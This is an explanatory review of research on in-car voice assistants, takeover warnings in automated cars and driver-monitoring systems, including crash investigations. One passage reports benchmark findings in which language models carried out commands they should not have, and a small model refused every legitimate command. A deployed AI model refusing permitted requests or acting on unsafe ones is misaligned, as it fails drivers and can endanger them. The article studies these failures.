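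Each driver followed directions on the car's screen, made hands-free calls to an experimenter, asked Gemini Live single questions, had longer conversations with it, and did a demanding memory task that involved judging whether sums were correct while memorising a list of words. The directions stayed on the screen throughout, without spoken guidance.

The researchers measured mental load with the detection response task, in which drivers had to respond to a buzz on the collarbone. Eye-tracking glasses recorded glances at the screen.

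| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at screen | Total time looking at screen | Average look at road between glances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 10.8 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 9.8 s |
| Gemini Live, single question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 3.9 s |
| Gemini Live, longer conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 7.4 s |
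| Memory task | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

Drivers missed almost the same share of signals while talking to Gemini Live as while talking on the phone. They missed significantly fewer during the longer conversations than during the memory task, but the difference between single questions and the memory task was not statistically significant. Exponent, the consulting firm that ran the study, says single questions and longer conversations were both less demanding than the memory task, which slightly overstates the results.

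Response times averaged 0.89 seconds with directions only, 0.99 in the longer Gemini conversations and 1.03 in the memory task. These averages add little to the findings because drivers missed more than a fifth of the signals in every condition. Under the international standard for this test, response times alone are not enough when people miss that many.

The test may also not be sensitive enough to distinguish an AI conversation from a phone call. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones better than it distinguishes between moderate ones. Eleven drivers disagreed that Gemini Live took the same mental effort as a phone call, and six of them said it took more.

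Conversations did not become more demanding as they went on. The researchers found no upward trend in misses or response times up to 14 turns or six minutes, and had too little data beyond that.

Glances averaged well under NHTSA's two-second limit, the closest available benchmark for a voice interface. Only the single questions met NHTSA's 12-second limit on total looking time. The longer conversations averaged less than 12 seconds, but too many drivers went over. Those conversations did meet an older industry limit of 20 seconds.

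The totals make single questions look less distracting than they were, because each exchange lasted only about 35 seconds. Drivers spent roughly 16% of that time looking at the screen, compared with 5.5% when they only had directions to follow. Between glances, they looked back at the road for less than four seconds, which is shorter than the six seconds Monk and colleagues treat as enough to rebuild awareness of the traffic. Drivers probably looked at the screen partly because they had to tap it twice to start Gemini Live. A wake word or a steering-wheel button might avoid much of this.

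Google funded the study, helped conceive it and contributed to the decision to submit it for publication. Two of the five authors, Gregory Fitch and Dara Gruber, work at Google. Fitch also co-wrote some of the earlier research the paper relies on, including studies of hands-free calls and one of the two sources for the six-second figure. The paper reports some unwelcome results, such as the longer conversations exceeding NHTSA's limit, but a team without ties to Google should repeat the work.

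### What "comparable to a hands-free call" implies

Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the safe deployment of conversational assistants in cars. That conclusion depends on hands-free calls being safe, and the evidence on their safety is mixed.

In experiments, talking impairs drivers. A 2018 meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues, which Monk and colleagues cite, found that drivers talking on the phone reacted more slowly to hazards and detected fewer targets. Talking to a passenger had a similar effect. But in naturalistic studies, which record everyday driving, phone and passenger conversations were not associated with more crashes or near-crashes.

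Drivers may make up for the extra load by slowing down, leaving a bigger gap or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult. They may also make more of their calls on easy stretches of road, which would make calling look safer than it is. Either way, the good record depends partly on drivers choosing when to talk. The Gemini study couldn't test this because the experimenters chose when drivers did each task.

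Drivers might also talk to an assistant for longer than they would on the phone. Exponent says it tested a version of Gemini "designed to encourage extended voice-based conversations". Even if each minute is no more demanding than a phone call, drivers who talk for more of the journey spend more time with less attention to spare. The naturalistic studies covered conversations with people, so they can't show how drivers will behave with an assistant that is always available.

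### Steadier driving and sleepy drivers

A simulator study at Virginia Tech produced a more favourable result. Bond and colleagues had 40 people drive a simulated car with no automation under three conditions: without an assistant, with one that used scripted lines, and with one based on ChatGPT. Drivers varied less in their acceleration, braking and lane position with the ChatGPT-based assistant than in the other two conditions. They also rated it more competent than the scripted assistant and trusted it more.

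This doesn't contradict the Gemini study, because Bond and colleagues measured how steadily people drove, while Monk and colleagues measured how many signals drivers missed. Steady driving is useful in itself, but it is weak evidence that a driver would notice a pedestrian.

Conversation may also help a bored or tired driver stay alert. The European Transport Safety Council's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) summarises an experiment by British and Chinese researchers on simulated late-night drives. They compared five conditions: no interaction with a voice assistant, passive listening, listening for meaning, repeating phrases and answering questions. Repeating and answering worked best. Drivers felt less sleepy, kept their lane better, paid more attention to the road and showed more physical signs of alertness.

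The same mental effort that slows an alert driver could therefore help a drowsy one. Bond and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a verbal task improved lane keeping towards the end of an 80 to 90 minute drive. But if an assistant makes drivers feel less sleepy, some of them could keep driving when they should stop. A simulated drive can't show which effect would matter more on real journeys.

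### How much to say while working

Some requests, such as finding an address in an email and planning a charging stop on the way, keep the driver waiting for half a minute or more. Kirmayr and colleagues tested whether an assistant should stay silent during that time or report its progress. They recruited 45 people through a car company and seated them in a stationary car mock-up. In half the tasks, participants also kept a simulated car in its lane by clicking a mouse.

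The tasks took 26 or 45 seconds, and the assistant gave scripted replies at fixed times. In the silent version, a click and an on-screen message confirmed the request, and the spoken answer began after 18 or 33 seconds. In the other version, the assistant gave an update about every five seconds and ended with a shorter summary.

Participants rated the assistant about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale when it gave updates during the wait, and they trusted it slightly more. They were also less frustrated, but their ratings of mental demand did not change significantly.

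The experiment measured only participants' ratings, so it can't show whether updates make drivers more likely to miss a hazard. Participants did not rate the workload significantly higher when steering than when parked, which suggests that clicking a mouse was a weak substitute for driving. The assistant always showed its updates on a screen, so the experiment did not test speech alone.

In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer once the assistant had proved reliable. They wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, and to check with them before doing something consequential such as sending an email. Many also wanted a way to mute it, especially with music playing or passengers in the car.

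Light could replace some of the talking. In the lab part of *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, 18 of 24 people preferred coloured ambient light to conventional visual feedback or none, but they still needed sound.

### When the assistant gets it wrong

On 25 February 2026, a driver in China asked a Lynk & Co car to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights instead and crashed into a highway guardrail, according to Caixin Global's *Smart car that mistakenly turned off headlights sparks safety debate* (2026). Global Times reported that the driver had tried and failed to turn the headlights back on. Lynk & Co apologised and sent out a software update that let drivers turn off the headlights only by hand while the car was moving. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that owners' tests suggested other brands might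 have similar faults.

The update blocked a dangerous action however the car interpreted the words, so it didn't depend on better speech recognition. Afroze and colleagues recommend this kind of separate safeguard after testing how well five language models decide whether to carry out a command. Their 202 scenarios specify who is speaking, what the car is doing and which functions are available. For example, unlocking the doors may be fine in a parked car but not at highway speed. The model could carry out the command, refuse, ask for clarification or confirmation, tell the driver to use a manual control, respond to an emergency, or take no action because the car lacked the function.

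The three larger models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, chose the same answer as the researchers in 83% to 89% of scenarios. Each carried out two or three of the 161 commands that it should not have carried out immediately. They also failed to ask for clarification in 5% to 25% of the cases that needed it. These error rates are high for a system that can unlock doors, though they would be low for a chatbot.

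A low rate of wrong actions can also be misleading. With only general safety instructions, a small Llama model took no wrong actions because it refused all 41 commands it should have carried out. More specific rules cut those refusals to 17 but led to six wrong actions.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests an assistant in longer exchanges with a simulated user. The assistant has 58 functions and must follow 19 rules, such as never using high beams and fog lights together. Some tasks are ambiguous. In others, the researchers remove a function or some information, and the assistant passes only if it tells the user that it can't do the task. The main measure is the share of tasks the assistant passes in all three attempts. GPT-5 solved 68% of the ambiguous tasks at least once but only 36% all three times, often because it acted before it had enough information. A driver's request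 may therefore not work every time.

Newer entries have improved on some of these results. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) reached 60% on the three-attempt measure, on a hidden set of 30 tasks, by building many of the rules into ordinary software instead of leaving them to the model. It scored the same with a small open model as with GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.5 version tied for fourth among 21 entries.

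Checking an assistant's actions before the car carries them out can make the driver wait longer. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 with software that reviewed each proposed action first. Their system passed 53% of the hidden tasks in all three attempts, against 50% for the organisers' baseline, but took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2. Matveev's faster version took a median of about three seconds for a whole task, so the delay depends heavily on the design.

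An assistant can also endanger a driver by giving a bad answer. The *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), supported by BMW, challenged researchers to find questions that make a car-manual assistant leave out a necessary safety warning. In *LoCar* (2026), eleven language models responded appropriately to harmful navigation questions 85% of the time on average, but one model did so only 58% of the time.

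These tests show little about how accurately an assistant recognizes speech. CAR-bench uses text, and Afroze and colleagues assume a perfect transcript. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) uses live speech, with 30 spoken commands and four language models, but records it through a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone. It also compares the results with those of a simple keyword system, so a match doesn't prove that the command was right. Euro NCAP's voice test uses a native speaker. None of these tests shows how often an assistant misunderstands a driver who has a strong accent and is travelling at highway speed with children talking in the back.

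Language support can also fail in less obvious ways. Polestar's 2022 service bulletin *Google assistant voice commands not responding* describes a fault that affected only US English. The affected features included the lane-keeping aid.

In the Gemini study, weak mobile reception sometimes cut the assistant off, and some drivers initially talked over it, which made it start a new reply before finishing the last one. The researchers replaced trials that had technical failures with practice trials, so their results mostly describe conversations that worked. Assistants that remember people's preferences over weeks can also get them wrong. *VehicleMemBench* (2026) found that language models used the car's functions well when given the correct preferences of several users, but struggled to build up and retrieve a record of those preferences themselves.

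## Which warnings bring a driver back to the wheel in time?

Drivers who are busy with something else respond faster to a takeover request they can hear or feel than to one they can only see. Combining sound and vibration probably saves a little more time. But response times to reasonable signals mostly differ by a few tenths of a second, while holding a phone can delay a driver by more than a second. The time the car allows usually matters more than the choice of signal. A quick response can also be a poor one, because drivers can grip the wheel long before they understand the traffic. The AI here is the software the driver supervises, which drives the car and detects its own limits. Most of the experiments replace it with a scripted simulation, and the warnings themselves don't require AI.

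### From the signal to the first movement

Suppose that a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h, or about 33 metres per second, while the driver watches a video. A takeover then goes roughly like this:

1. The car detects something it can't handle, such as a blocked lane or missing lane markings. The time left before it gets there is the time budget.
2. The car issues a takeover request by light, sound, vibration or some combination.
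3. The driver notices, stops watching and puts down anything they are holding.
4. The driver looks up at the road.
5. Their hands go to the wheel and a foot goes to the pedals.
6. They work out what is wrong and decide whether to brake, steer or simply carry on.
7. They act.

The steps overlap, and drivers often have their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) define takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually define that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10%. Liang and colleagues call the time budget minus the takeover time the takeover buffer. For example, a driver who uses three seconds of a seven-second budget has a buffer of four seconds.

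Researchers judge takeover quality by how hard the driver brakes after taking control, how sharply the car moves sideways and how close it comes to a collision. A faster takeover can be a worse one, because drivers with little time to respond tend to brake and steer abruptly. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers at 120 km/h took over in 2.10 seconds on average when they had five seconds to respond, and in 2.89 seconds when they had seven.

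Drivers take much longer to understand the traffic situation than to grip the wheel. Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis from Rice University, cites research suggesting that drivers need 7 to 12 seconds after a takeover request to regain awareness of the situation, and up to 20 to judge the relative speeds of surrounding vehicles. A driver who takes over in three seconds may therefore drive for several seconds or longer without being fully aware of the situation.

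### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of takeover times, covers 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, looked for correlations across all the studies, and fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of information. The model predicts 2.15 seconds for a common experimental set-up: a Level 3 car, an urgent situation, a request that includes sound, a driver doing a visual task with empty hands, and no other traffic to consider. The table shows the prediction when one condition changes, with the difference converted into distance at 120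 km/h.

| Change to the set-up | Predicted takeover time | Difference in distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vibration added to the request | 1.80 s | 12 m less |
| No visual task | 1.95 s | 7 m less |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s | 14 m more |
| No sound or vibration | 2.66 s | 17 m more |
| Driver holding a device | 2.71 s | 19 m more |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s | 20 m more |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s | 43 m more |

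Comparisons within studies showed larger effects for some of these factors. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers took to take over. Sound and vibration requests each got drivers to take over 1.41 seconds faster than purely visual ones, though each figure rests on five studies or fewer. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a request should not be visual only, but that the choice of channel otherwise mattered relatively little. They recommended training drivers and keeping devices out of their hands over inventing new kinds of signal.

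Later work supports the point about hands. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) pooled experiments on Level 3 driving only. Having to put something down lengthened takeover time by 0.625 standard deviations, a medium effect. Visual tasks lengthened it by 0.326 standard deviations compared with non-visual ones. How closely the task's mental demands resembled those of driving made very little difference (0.096). The analysis covers only takeover time, so it can't show whether drivers who had been holding something also drove worse afterwards.

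### One signal or several

*The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers' Response Time* (Zhu et al., 2025) pooled 308 studies from 60 articles to find which channels work best for driver warnings in general. The literature search ran up to 2021. Many of the warnings were for people driving manually, such as alerts about a car braking ahead. In the table, a positive Hedges' g means that drivers responded faster to the warning named first.

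| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound against no warning | 0.98 | 0.34 to 1.61 |
| Touch against no warning | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 |
| Visual against no warning | 0.83 | −0.50 to 2.16 |
| Touch against visual | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 |
| Sound against visual | 0.42 | −0.12 to 0.97 |
| Touch against sound | 0.11 | −0.40 to 0.61 |
| All three against sound and touch | 0.26 | −0.25 to 0.77 |

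Drivers responded significantly faster to sound and touch together than to either alone. Adding a visual signal to that pair brought no reliable gain. Zhu and colleagues call touch potentially the best single channel, but their results don't support this, since touch and sound were practically tied. They also did not show that visual warnings are useless. Their average benefit was large, but the results varied so much that the true effect could be zero.

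*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a smaller analysis from the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo, China, combines 19 studies and covers only takeover requests. Drivers generally responded faster to haptic signals than to visual ones, especially during a visual task, and combined signals could be faster still. Signals to the hand often worked faster than signals through the seat, although this depended on context.

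An earlier version of the analysis reached a different result for combined signals. *Investigating the effect of haptic feedback-based takeover request in supporting takeover performance* (Lan, 2025) reports that haptic signals to the hand were superior to both visual and combined signals. The two findings may be compatible, because Lan's is about the hand and the later one is about haptic signals overall. But dividing 19 studies by body location and type of comparison leaves small groups, so a few experiments could reverse the ranking.

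Lan also tested touch feedback on the face, where focused ultrasound worked best on the lips. In *Exploring the Impact of Haptic Feedback Locations and Mid-air Haptic Technology*, 32 people had faster simple reactions to touch on the face than on the hand. A simple reaction is only the start of a takeover, and drivers may not want warnings delivered to their lips.

### Two experiments that disagree

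In *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Cui, 2025), 30 people watched a television series on a phone in a holder while a simulated car drove through a city at 50 km/h. Each person received four takeover requests, each seven seconds before a collision, for example with a pedestrian or a crashed car. The signals were a red message on the dashboard, a spoken instruction to take over immediately, and a vibrating cushion on the seat back. Three of the requests each used a different pair of signals, and one used all three.

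A 2019 experiment by Yoon, Kim and Ji, listed by Liang and colleagues, also had people watch a video before an urgent takeover. The table shows both experiments. Wang and colleagues measured the time until the driver had gripped the wheel with both hands and braked, so only the ranking of the signals can be compared, not the times.

| Signal | Yoon, Kim and Ji: takeover time | Wang and colleagues: takeover time | Wang and colleagues: failed takeovers |
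| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual | 2.42 s | – | – |
| Sound | 2.23 s | – | – |
| Vibration | 2.18 s | – | – |
| Visual and sound | 1.97 s | 3.55 s | 2 of 28 |
| Sound and vibration | 2.05 s | 3.55 s | 2 of 29 |
| Visual and vibration | 1.88 s | 6.33 s | 8 of 28 |
| All three | 1.95 s | 3.06 s | 1 of 29 |

The visual signal with vibration had the shortest average time in one experiment and was by far the worst in the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that sound is essential, but their sound was a spoken sentence that told drivers what to do. The vibration came from a cushion that only buzzed, so drivers had to look at the dashboard to find out why. The benefit may have come from the words as much as from the use of sound. The cushion was also an ordinary massage product, and a stronger or better-placed vibration could have done better.

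Several of the paper's statistics can't be right. It reports a significant difference in braking with an F value of 0.661, which is too small to be significant, and average ranks of up to 163 for only 114 takeovers. The count of failed takeovers is more useful because it doesn't depend on those tests.

Other differences help to explain the wider disagreement over combined signals:

- In very urgent situations everyone hurries, which leaves little room for a better signal to help. All the combinations in the 2019 experiment fell within 0.2 seconds of each other, while individual drivers varied by about a second.
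- Adding vibration to a visual signal fills a large gap, because the driver may not be looking. Adding it to a loud sound fills a smaller one.
- The driver's task matters. In the 2019 experiment, vibration alone was slightly faster than sound alone for people watching a video (2.18 against 2.23 seconds) but slower for people on the phone (2.49 against 2.32).
- Some warnings call for a much simpler response. Pandey cites a test of lane-departure alerts in which seat vibration alone beat both sound and the combination. Those drivers were already steering and needed only a small correction.

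### Seven metres or 233

At 120 km/h a car covers about 233 metres in seven seconds. A signal that gets the driver's attention 0.2 seconds sooner would shorten that distance by about 7 metres, or 3%.

Those 7 metres hardly matter for most drivers. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the car travels 91 metres before the driver takes over, which leaves 142 metres. Emergency braking on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, takes 69 metres, so the driver can stop with about 73 metres to spare.

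A few tenths of a second can matter a great deal when a driver is slow to take over. Someone who takes more than about 4.9 seconds can't stop before the obstacle, even with emergency braking. A driver who brakes 0.2 seconds too late would need another 7 metres to stop. The car would still hit the obstacle at about 37 km/h, because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows. Most of the danger lies in the long tail of slow takeovers, which average takeover times don't show.

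Extra time still helps more than a slightly better signal. In the experiment with five-second and seven-second time budgets, the extra two seconds gave drivers another 67 metres. They responded more slowly, which used up 26 of those metres but still left them 40 metres better off. Keeping a phone out of the driver's hand saves about 44 metres, according to the within-study figure from Zhang and colleagues. Replacing a purely visual request with sound or vibration saves about 47. The channel therefore matters a lot when the driver might otherwise miss the request. Once the request includes a clear sound or vibration, further refinement helps much less.

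Giving the driver more time also has limits. To give a driver fifteen seconds at 120 km/h, the car must detect the problem 500 metres ahead, which may require a map or a message from another vehicle. Liang and colleagues found that recommended time budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers used different speeds and different definitions of a good takeover. They favour a budget that adapts to the driver and the situation. Researchers in one study they cite judged seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

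### Vibration before any takeover is needed

A car could also keep the driver informed before they need to take over. In a thesis posted online in March 2026, Pandey tested this with 134 students aged 18 to 24. They played the phone game *Fruit Ninja* in front of a recorded drive that stood in for a Level 4 car. Half of them wore an armband with two small motors and had learned five vibration patterns, one each for an accident, a traffic jam, road works, an animal on the road and a closed road. The armband gave the pattern 25 seconds before the car reached the problem.

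Students with the armband identified 4.3 of the five situations on average, compared with 3.3 for those without. They looked up at the road 36 times during the drive, while those without it looked up 134 times. Their game scores were no worse, and they did not find the vibrations disruptive.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than Pandey's interpretation that the armband maintains situation awareness. The screen went blank five seconds after each vibration, well before the car reached the problem, so students with the armband mostly had to answer by remembering what the pattern meant. Knowing there is an accident ahead is useful, but it doesn't tell the driver which lane is clear or whether another car is alongside. On questions about what would happen next, the armband made a reliable difference in only one of the five situations.

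Glancing up less is convenient in a car that never needs the driver, but in a Level 3 car, a driver who has hardly looked up may have more to catch up on when the takeover request comes. Nobody in the experiment had to take over, and the steering wheel wasn't connected, so the experiment can't show whether fewer glances make taking over harder.

The vibration patterns also had to be easy to tell apart. Students did worst on the pattern for road works, which some of them confused with the one for an animal. A driver would have more patterns to mix up in a car that also vibrates for lane departures and takeover requests.

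### How a warning can fail

Drivers can miss a vibration on a rough road or through a thick coat, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Music and conversation can mask a sound, and a driver under heavy load can fail to notice one that is audible. Using both covers some of these failures, because a driver who misses the vibration on a rough road may still hear the sound. *Haptic Icons* tested vibration signals in a moving simulator with realistic noise and shaking. Some patterns improved changes between driving modes compared with conventional sounds, but the evidence came from participants' ratings.

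A takeover request that comes long before the driver can see any problem may look like a false alarm, and the driver may ignore it. Liang and colleagues cite this as a danger of very long time budgets. Repeated false alarms would presumably make drivers more likely to ignore requests, just as they make hospital staff more likely to ignore alarms.

A warning can also be too alarming. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers took over equally quickly after sound with vibration and after sound with a visual message, but they braked harder after the vibration. The researchers suggest that vibration made the situation feel more urgent. Their braking statistics are among the doubtful ones, so this is weak evidence, but hard braking on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

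Takeover time does not show whether a driver understands the situation. A driver can grip the wheel within two seconds, make a small steering movement that meets the usual definition of a takeover, and then steer into an occupied lane. Vibration on one side of the seat might help by showing where the hazard is. Zhang and colleagues found that such directional signals did not shorten takeover time, but noted that they could still improve takeover quality. In an earlier experiment that Pandey cites, seat vibrations signalling approaching vehicles led drivers to check their mirrors more often straight after a takeover request. Another approach is to transfer control gradually through the steering wheel, so that the driver isn't suddenly in sole control.

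### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets approval rules for Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which came into force in January 2021 with a speed cap of 60 km/h. In 2022, governments adopted a proposal to raise the cap to 130 km/h (UNECE, *UN R157*, 2022).

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand, and it doesn't leave the choice of channel entirely to the carmaker:

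- The request must include a visual signal together with sound, vibration or both.
- Within four seconds it must become more insistent and, unless the car is standing still, include a haptic warning.
- The car's own displays must stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving as soon as the request begins.
- If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. Unless there is a severe fault, it may begin this manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

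These rules fit the evidence fairly well, because they rule out a purely visual request and add vibration for a driver who has missed the sound. Blanking the car's screen removes one distraction, but not a phone in the driver's hand. The regulation also allows for drivers who grip the wheel without understanding the situation. If the driver takes hold of the wheel but doesn't steer or use the pedals, the system may hand over only once it has confirmed that the driver is attentive. It can check where the driver is looking, but not whether they understand what they see.

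The last rule in the list also changes what "in time" means. In most experiments on urgent requests, the car hits something unless the driver acts. An approved system has to keep driving during the request and deal with emergencies itself, so if the driver responds slowly, the car should normally stop without crashing, although a stationary car in a motorway lane is still a hazard.

### Very little evidence from real roads

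Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used a real car. Simulator studies probably rank the signals in roughly the right order, but their takeover times may not be accurate. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, which may slow them down. They also know a request is coming, and in most of the studies they took over several times, which speeds them up. On the road, an owner might get one request in several weeks, after an hour of nothing happening. The average times also leave out people who never responded.

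The main figures from real vehicles that Liang and colleagues cite cover 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. These takeovers took 1.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.72 seconds in the research literature, and the averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers were most likely trained testers who were watching the road and expecting to intervene, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone would respond after watching a film for half an hour.

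## How does a car check that someone is supervising it?

A car with partial automation can check whether there is force or touch on the steering wheel and where the driver's face and eyes are pointing. It has to infer attention from these signals, and drivers can pass both checks while attending to something else. In a month-long study, new users of Tesla's Autopilot learned to silence its reminders quickly, and some then went back to what they had been doing. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Ford's camera system classified the drivers as attentive seconds before they hit stationary cars. Escalating alerts do change drivers' behaviour, but mostly towards whatever the sensor accepts. AI drives the car under the driver's supervision and, in cars with a cabin camera, also monitors the driver, whereas a steering-wheel sensor doesn't need AI.

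### Checking the hands

A torque sensor measures how hard the driver is turning the steering wheel. Even a relaxed hand usually adds small forces while the car steers, so the software treats those forces as a sign that someone is holding on. If it detects none for a set time, it prompts the driver to apply some. Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-on mode. In hands-on mode, the first prompt appears after 15 seconds, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Some other cars have a touch-sensitive wheel, which can detect a hand that is resting still.

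Torque sensors can miss a hand that is on the wheel or mistake something else for one. A light grip may not move the wheel enough to register. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, reports that about half of Autopilot's warnings in one study came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Anything that pulls on the wheel can register as a hand, including a leg or a weight that the driver has attached. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who sometimes steered with a leg at over 55 mph (89 km/h) while the automated steering was off.

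Detecting hands on the wheel also doesn't show where the driver is looking. The NTSB has urged six carmakers that relied on steering-wheel torque alone to find a better measure. It considers five of their responses acceptable so far.

### Checking the eyes

A cabin camera measures gaze more directly. The NTSB report describes how this worked in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E:

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face.
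2. Software estimates the position of the head and the direction of the gaze.
3. It assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instrument display, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
4. If the gaze stays off the windscreen for five seconds without a break, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument display gets only the visual warning at first, and the chime three seconds later.
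5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a haptic alert. Finally it brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines.

Looking at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer.

The camera films the driver, so it doesn't show what the driver can see. An object held between the steering wheel and the windscreen is out of its view. Ford designed the system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. Like other systems that track gaze, it also mostly misses a driver who is lost in thought.

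### How a reminder can teach the wrong habit

The NTSB describes overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it where it wasn't designed to work. Some overreliance comes from weeks of driving a car that rarely needs help. In an IIHS survey that the NTSB cites, the share of owners comfortable treating their partially automated car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

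The interface can make this worse, because it defines what the driver has to do to count as attentive. Drivers learn to nudge the wheel if that ends the reminder. IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed this in 14 people who had never used partial automation and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study.

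Autopilot relied only on a torque sensor at the time. When the sensor detected no hands on the wheel, the car showed an icon, a written instruction and a flashing blue light. The driver could respond by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the indicator stalk or moving a dial. Otherwise the car gave increasingly loud and prominent alerts, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

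The participants drove a little over 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. During each alert, and in the ten seconds before and after it, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once an alert had stopped. The fall in escalations alone would suggest that they had become much more attentive.

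The drop in escalations is based on only 72 events, and the study had so few drivers that one or two of them could account for much of the drop. The study also had no comparison group driving without reminders, and such a group might have been even less attentive.

Tesla has since changed its monitoring. It began using the cabin camera to check for inattention in 2021, and in December 2023 it agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards, as CBT News reports. The remedy was a software update with more alerts. According to CarExpert, the road-safety regulator later found that some of the changes were optional and drivers could reverse them. The month-long study therefore shows how people adapt to a torque sensor but doesn't measure how Teslas monitor drivers today.

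### The Volvo study

Reagan and colleagues studied 29 Boston-area drivers, who each used a Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The car's Pilot Assist steered and controlled speed, but drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The second update made the hands-on-wheel warning more insistent, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that began to pulse.

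All three groups ate, groomed themselves or handled electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it. The two earlier groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The last group was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist throughout the month, even though only that group had the escalating warnings.

That doesn't show the new warnings backfired, because the groups differed in other ways that could explain the result. The researchers recruited people who drove more on highways for the last group. They told that group mainly about the system's benefits and demonstrated it, whereas the earlier groups heard about its limits. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and if they picked easy stretches of road, they might have been more distracted there anyway.

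Self-reports agree with the video evidence. In AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), drivers reported doing more things unrelated to driving as they gained experience with partial automation. They were also less likely to report using it in riskier road conditions, which suggests that some allow for its limits.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise switched on

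The NTSB investigated two crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The drivers of the stationary cars died, and both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the Ford | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
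| Speed limit | 113 km/h | 72 km/h (work zone) |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| What the Ford driver was doing | Looking at the central screen, probably for directions | Probably using a phone |
| Alerts in the last 30 seconds | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Mostly the central screen | Windscreen throughout |
| System's verdict in those 5 seconds | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
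| Driver affected by alcohol | Driver of the struck car | Driver of the Ford |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked back at the road after each for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each look at the road reset the timer. No single look at the screen exceeded NHTSA's two-second guideline, although together they took up four of the five seconds. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

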